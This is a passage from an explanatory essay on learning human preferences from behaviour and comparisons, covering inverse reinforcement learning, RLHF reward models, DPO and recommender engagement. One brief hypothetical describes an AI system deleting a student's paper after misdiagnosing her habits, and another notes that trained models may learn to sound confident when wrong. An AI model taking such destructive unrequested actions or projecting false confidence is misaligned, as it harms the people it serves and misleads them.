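| To avoid nuts | Sensibly, but he is wrong about the pesto | soup |
| Pasta with pesto, whatever is in it | Perfectly | the pasta |
| Nothing in particular | He takes the pasta whatever he wants | anything |
| To eat nuts | He takes the dish he thinks least likely to contain them | the dish with the most nuts |

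A forecaster could use any of the four, as with Hugo's lunches, but the assistant needs to know which is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the problem is general:

1. Behaviour results from a person's aims and from a "planner", which turns aims into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and limits.
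2. An observer sees only behaviour. Suppose the observer even knows what the person would do in every possible situation.
3. For any behaviour and any aims, some planner produces that behaviour from those aims. One such planner ignores the aims and always produces the behaviour.
4. The behaviour therefore rules out no aims at all.
5. Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Here, the simplicity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.
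6. Any explanation that fits also contains a description of the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest such description. Some absurd explanations come very close to this minimum. One is that the person wants nothing and acts this way regardless. Another is that at each moment she wants to do exactly what she does.
7. Reversing both the aims and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Every explanation therefore has a mirror image with the opposite aims that is about equally simple.
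8. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies.

The first four steps are hard to dispute once we allow any planner. Steps 6 and 7 depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language that expresses the reasonable explanation in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

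They argue for step 8 but don't prove it. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to account for why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the argument that simplicity is not enough doesn't depend on step 8. Even if the reasonable explanation were the simplest, its mirror image would be nearly as simple, and acting on it would mean choosing the worst actions instead of the best.

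Suppose someone tells Jonas about the nuts and he switches to soup. He may have wanted to avoid nuts all along, which is the natural conclusion, or he may have liked the pesto until someone mentioned nuts. More data would not show which is true, because Step 2 already assumes that the observer knows how he would respond.

### Do modest assumptions solve the problem?

People infer each other's aims all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are not learned from observation. One reply is that such assumptions can be modest. The assistant could identify Jonas's mistake by assuming only that he is fairly sensible and that people with allergies want to stay well.

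Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this reply on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small mazes with rewarding and harmful squares. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also made random errors.

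A neural network learned how each kind of person planned and what they wanted. The researchers assumed that a person plans the same way in similar mazes. That assumption alone can't rule out the mirror-image explanation, which also uses one planner everywhere. In one version, they therefore also assumed that people are close to rational, and built this in by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner. In another, they told the network what people wanted in some of the mazes. The table shows the reward someone would get by acting on the inferred aims, as a share of the maximum.

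| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learn the planner, with some aims known | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86% |
| Assume perfect planning with logit error | 80% |
| Assume perfect planning | 67% |
| Learn the planner from scratch | 3% |

Learning from scratch predicted the simulated person's moves best, but the aims it inferred were almost useless for guiding action. When the person was a perfect planner, this method predicted 72% of moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the method that started from a model of a perfect planner. Yet acting on its inferred aims earned only 3% of the maximum reward, compared with 89% for the other method. An analyst who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that was worse for guiding action.

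The experiment supports the reply only for people who fit the assumptions. The simulated people were mostly close to rational and had the same bias in every maze, whereas Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people's biases probably vary by task. The network was also an imperfect planner. When the researchers replaced it with an exact model of a perfect planner, the share for simulated people who planned perfectly rose to 98%.

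Tasks with known aims offer another approach. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes learning from such tasks how aims lead to behaviour. It cites a study that estimated people's driving skill using the knowledge that they don't want to hit obstacles. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar study of professional tennis players. If servers want only to win the game, their serve directions reveal how likely they think each direction is to win it. Similarly, if the assistant knew from a medical form that Jonas wanted to avoid nuts, his orders would reveal what he believed about the pesto.

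A person's bias can make their preferences easier to infer if the analyst knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so an analyst can't tell from her behaviour which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. But an analyst who didn't know he was an optimist might conclude that he didn't mind falling in.

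Modest assumptions can therefore be enough in practice. This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because we still can't infer from behaviour alone that people are fairly rational or that servers want to win.

### Utility for a sequence of steps

Even if the analyst knows how aims lead to behaviour, some ambiguity remains, especially when people make a series of decisions that affect one another. A reward function assigns utility to each step in a sequence of actions, and this reward can depend on the situation before the step, the action and the situation after it.

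The utility of a whole sequence is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. If the discount factor is 0.9, a reward counts for 90% of its value when it comes one step later and 81% when it comes two steps later. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The best policy has the highest expected total reward.

Suppose a robot carries lunch from the kitchen to the hall and then to an office. The first step has a reward of −1 and the second a reward of 9, for a total of 8 without discounting. If an analyst adds 5 to the reward for entering the hall and subtracts 5 from the reward for leaving it, the rewards become 4 and 4, and the total is still 8. More generally, the best policy always stays the same if the analyst gives every place a number, adds it to the reward for arriving there, and subtracts it from the reward for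 leaving. This change is called potential shaping.

Different reward functions can also produce the same behavior when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the robot can use a lift that works half the time. The reward for trying the lift might be 0 whether or not it works, or 100 when it works and −100 when it doesn't. The average is 0 in both cases, so the robot would behave the same way.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out how much ambiguity remains after unlimited data of different kinds. They assume the analyst knows the discount factor, how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and the size of any random error.

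| Data | What the analyst still can't determine |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | any difference that leaves the same actions best |
| Behaviour with logit error | potential shaping, and how an average reward divides between possible outcomes |
| Comparisons of parts of sequences, with logit error | only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Comparisons of whole sequences, with logit error | potential shaping that gives all starting points the same number, and the rewards of steps that no sequence reaches |
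| Choices between lotteries over whole sequences | the same as the row above, and the unit |
| Error-free comparisons of whole sequences | at least as much as for lotteries |

Error-free comparisons of parts of sequences never determine the unit in which rewards are measured. In some environments they determine everything else about the rewards of steps that can happen, but in others they determine little more than the rewards' order and signs.

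Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the analyst only wants to find the best policy for the same environment. The exception is error-free comparisons, which may not determine the best policy. Optimal behaviour is enough to find the best policy for situations the person encounters, but the analyst could find that policy just by copying her.

Harmless ambiguity can become harmful in a new environment. If a repair makes the lift work 90% of the time, the average reward for trying it is 0 under the first reward function and 80 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any action whose chances of leading to each outcome have changed, the old behaviour does not limit what its average reward could be in the new environment. This result requires the reward to depend on the outcome of each step as well as on the action.

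Rawat and Rust show how easily a fitted reward function can fail in this way. An analyst can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often a person takes it. The model then fits her behaviour perfectly and implies that her behaviour is optimal. But if she walks to work because the bus is unreliable, the analyst would infer that she likes walking, and would keep recommending it after the bus service improved.

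Observing people in more than one environment can reduce ambiguity about their rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two environments identifies rewards up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. Combining two kinds of data also reduces ambiguity whenever each reveals something the other doesn't. Prior knowledge about the reward function may help less than hoped, since *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that adding it leaves this kind of analysis largely unchanged.

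### When the right order gives the wrong advice

An example from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, shows why even error-free comparisons of outcomes can fail to show which action is better. A safe action always has a reward of 0. A risky action is equally likely to lose 10 or produce a gain. If the gain is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is better. If the gain is 9, it is worth −0.5 on average, so the safe action is better. In both cases, someone who compares the outcomes without error ranks the gain first, the safe result second and the loss last.

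Choices between lotteries would settle the question, as they did for Ines's lunches. Random errors in comparisons would in principle settle it too, but could require a lot of data. With logit error at a scale of 1, a person would prefer the safe result to a gain of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and to a gain of 9 about once in 8,100.

The order of rewards can also be insufficient for choosing an action when outcomes are certain. Suppose the robot can reach an office by one difficult step with a reward of −10, or by two easier steps whose rewards equal each other. If each easier step has a reward of −4, the two-step route is better, with a total of −8. If each has a reward of −6, that route is worse, with a total of −12. Comparisons of single steps rank the easier steps higher in both cases, so they don't show which route is better.

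### Total reward and regret

Researchers who learn rewards from comparisons often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. They usually assume that people choose by the total reward within each clip, with logit error. Knox and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, there are three cases in which comparisons can fail to identify the best policy.

The first is when people make no errors, as in the examples above.

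The second case is a task that can take different numbers of steps. Suppose a robot gets −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If the analyst adds 2 to every reward, the robot gets 1 per step and should avoid the goal forever. The change raises the totals of two clips of the same length equally, so it doesn't affect which clip people prefer or how often, even if their choices include random error.

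The third case is when each clip shows a single step and the analyst doesn't know the discount factor. Comparisons might show that one option gives a reward of 1 now, and that another gives 0 now and 2 on the next step. The second option is better if the discount factor is 0.9 but worse if it is 0.4, and the analyst can't tell from single-step clips which discount factor is right.

These results seem to conflict with Skalse and colleagues' finding that noisy comparisons of clips of sequences reveal almost everything. The findings differ because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between clips of different lengths, including an empty clip with a reward of zero, and assume that the analyst knows the discount factor.

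Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best available. The regret of a step is the expected total reward from acting optimally, minus the expected total from taking the action chosen at that step and then acting optimally. The regret of a clip is the sum of the regrets of its steps.

One illustration compares two clips of driving. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the scrape lowers the reward in the second, while the crash in the first hasn't happened yet. The second has less regret, and most people would probably prefer it.

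If people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of clips of any fixed length are enough to identify the best policies. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal in each situation. The proof holds with or without random error. People would judge the risky action to be an equally good decision whether it led to the gain or the loss. In both cases, they would rank it above the safe action if the gain is 11 and below it if the gain is 9.

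To see which assumption fits people better, the researchers collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid where they earned or lost money, then compared pairs of short clips. The average prediction error (log loss) was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for random guessing. The regret model also led to nearly optimal policies more often when there were few comparisons. Both models worked well with larger samples, although the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model.

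A later paper, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), tries to repair the total-reward model by adding 50 pairs of clips with artificial answers, chosen to counteract the problem of adding a constant to every step. The regret model gave comparable results with and without these pairs, as expected if it doesn't have the problem.

Judging by regret requires people to recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues expect this assumption to be less accurate where people have less expertise. Jonas, who doesn't know that pesto contains nuts, would see no regret in a clip of someone with a nut allergy ordering it, so his comparisons would teach an assistant to order it.

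### How comparisons train language models

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually to imitate good answers. Next, they collect people's comparisons of answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard approach, which is to fit to these comparisons a Bradley–Terry reward model that scores each answer.

The developers then train the language model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. Zeng and colleagues give the formula for the ideal result. The new probability of answer y to prompt x is proportional to

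π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β),

where π₀ is its original probability, r is its score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and B scores 1 point higher. If β is 1, the new model gives B 40% of the time. If β is 0.5, it gives B 65% of the time.

Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model by using this formula in reverse. Changes in how likely the language model is to give each answer imply a difference in reward. Suppose β is 1, and training has made the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The implied difference is log 4, or 1.39, so under the Bradley–Terry model people should prefer the first answer 80% of the time. Training adjusts the language model until the implied percentages fit the comparisons as well as possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning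 for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats both methods as a logit model for two options, with the direct method using an implied difference in reward. The direct method is therefore subject to the same limits on what comparisons can reveal.

Comparisons identify only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, adding the same number to every answer's score for one prompt leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. The added number also cancels out of the formula above, so it doesn't change the ideal answers to that prompt. But if a recipe scores 7 and a legal answer scores 3, we can't conclude that the recipe is the better answer. If a developer sent every answer scoring below 4 to a human for checking, that threshold would mean something different for each prompt.

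Comparing answers with a standard reply such as "I can't answer that" would show which ones are better than no answer. It would not put scores for different prompts on one scale, because the standard reply is not equally good for every prompt. Declining a dangerous request, for example, is better than declining to give a recipe. Rawat and Rust likewise warn that in economic models, an analyst who assumes the wrong reward for a reference action can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

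The other limit, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, is that comparisons can't rank answers they don't link, as with the dishes. If annotators compared poems only with other poems, the scores would not show whether a poem was better than a plain explanation. The scoring model still scores every answer, but where comparisons are missing, the scores depend on how it generalises. Training can make this worse by steering the language model towards whatever scores highest, including answers unlike any that people judged. The penalty for moving away from the language model's original behaviour limits this but doesn't correct the scores.

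Knox and colleagues' third case also applies here, because developers usually treat a whole answer as a single step. Comparisons of single answers therefore don't show how much of a reply's immediate value to give up for a better conversation later, for example by asking a clarifying question first.

Even when comparisons are plentiful, the judgements they record may be mistaken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that annotators work under time pressure and may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong. As with Jonas, such a choice has two possible explanations. An annotator who picks a confident but false answer may like confidence, or she may want the truth and not know that the answer is false. A model trained as if the first were true will learn to sound confident. Questions with known answers could help separate the two explanations by showing how often confidence misleads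 her. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that if annotators also differ in their tastes, pairwise comparisons can't identify those tastes, which is the problem of pooled disagreement.

### Clicks and considered judgements

Companies that recommend videos or articles have far more data from clicks than from surveys. Apart from the effects of exposure, clicks can mislead because people impulsively click on things they wouldn't choose on reflection.

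*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that aims to make its users happy but observes only their engagement. In the model, users sometimes keep watching on impulse when they would prefer on reflection to stop.

In a simplified version, a viewer gains 2 units from each video worth her time and loses 1 unit for each video she watches on impulse afterwards. After the last good video, and after each one that follows, she keeps watching with some fixed probability. If this probability is 1/2, she watches one extra video on average, and if it is 5/6, she watches five.

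| | Good videos | Extra videos | Total watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| After adding more good videos | 9 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| After making videos harder to stop watching | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Both changes raise the number of videos watched from 6 to 10, but one nearly doubles the viewer's benefit and the other nearly halves it. A platform that tests changes by how much people watch would adopt either. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whether more engagement makes users happier depends on how the platform changes its content to increase engagement.

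Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested a remedy in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. In an online experiment with 6,488 participants, they compared recommenders that targeted people's actual preferences with recommenders that targeted the preferences people said they would ideally have. Recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, were more likely to say their time had been well spent, and were willing to pay more for the service.

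The results suggest that clicks and considered judgements can favour different recommendations, but the measures of benefit were also people's own reports. Someone who says she wants to read more foreign news may be describing how she would like to appear. A platform can check this by asking people later whether they are glad they read what it recommended.

### Trusting only unambiguous choices

When a person's choices conflict, an analyst could decline to say which of them reflects what is good for that person. Bernheim and Rangel (2009) develop this approach in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They describe each choice by the menu and the circumstances that might influence it, such as the default option or the order in which the options are listed. Under their strict criterion, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances.

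If the data cover every menu, this ranking can't contain a cycle, however inconsistent the person is. Suppose it placed curry above pasta, pasta above soup, and soup above curry. She would have to choose something from a menu of all three, but under this ranking she never chooses a dish when the one ranked above it is available.

The ranking may leave many comparisons undecided. If the viewer deletes the video app every morning and reinstalls it every night, the criterion doesn't determine whether she is better off with it. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the analyst to discard choices made when there is reason to think the person misunderstood her options.

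Suppose the canteen labels its dishes on some days, and Jonas takes the soup on those days and the pasta on the others. His choices conflict, so the criterion ranks neither dish above the other. If the analyst discards the days without labels, soup ranks above pasta. But if the canteen never labels its dishes, Jonas never takes soup when pasta is available, and the criterion ranks pasta higher. Choices that all agree can rest on the same mistake, as they did for the diner who looked only at the front counter.

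The alternative is to correct for the error and estimate what the person would choose without it. Shah and colleagues' method corrects for planning mistakes, and models of limited attention correct for options that people overlook. This approach can rank options that Bernheim and Rangel's criterion leaves unranked, and can overrule choices that are consistent but mistaken. But a correction requires the right model of the error. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, an analyst who assumed perfect planning got 87% of the maximum reward when the simulated person planned perfectly, but only 9% when the person sometimes made random errors.

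An AI system that misdiagnoses the cause of a person's behaviour can also harm them while trying to help. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. She probably underestimated the work. A system that attributed her behaviour to impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that she could write it again.

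Sometimes the analyst can remove the error instead of modelling it. The canteen could label the pesto and let Jonas choose again. This still assumes he chooses better when he knows what is in the food, but that assumption is easier to defend than a guess about what he believed.
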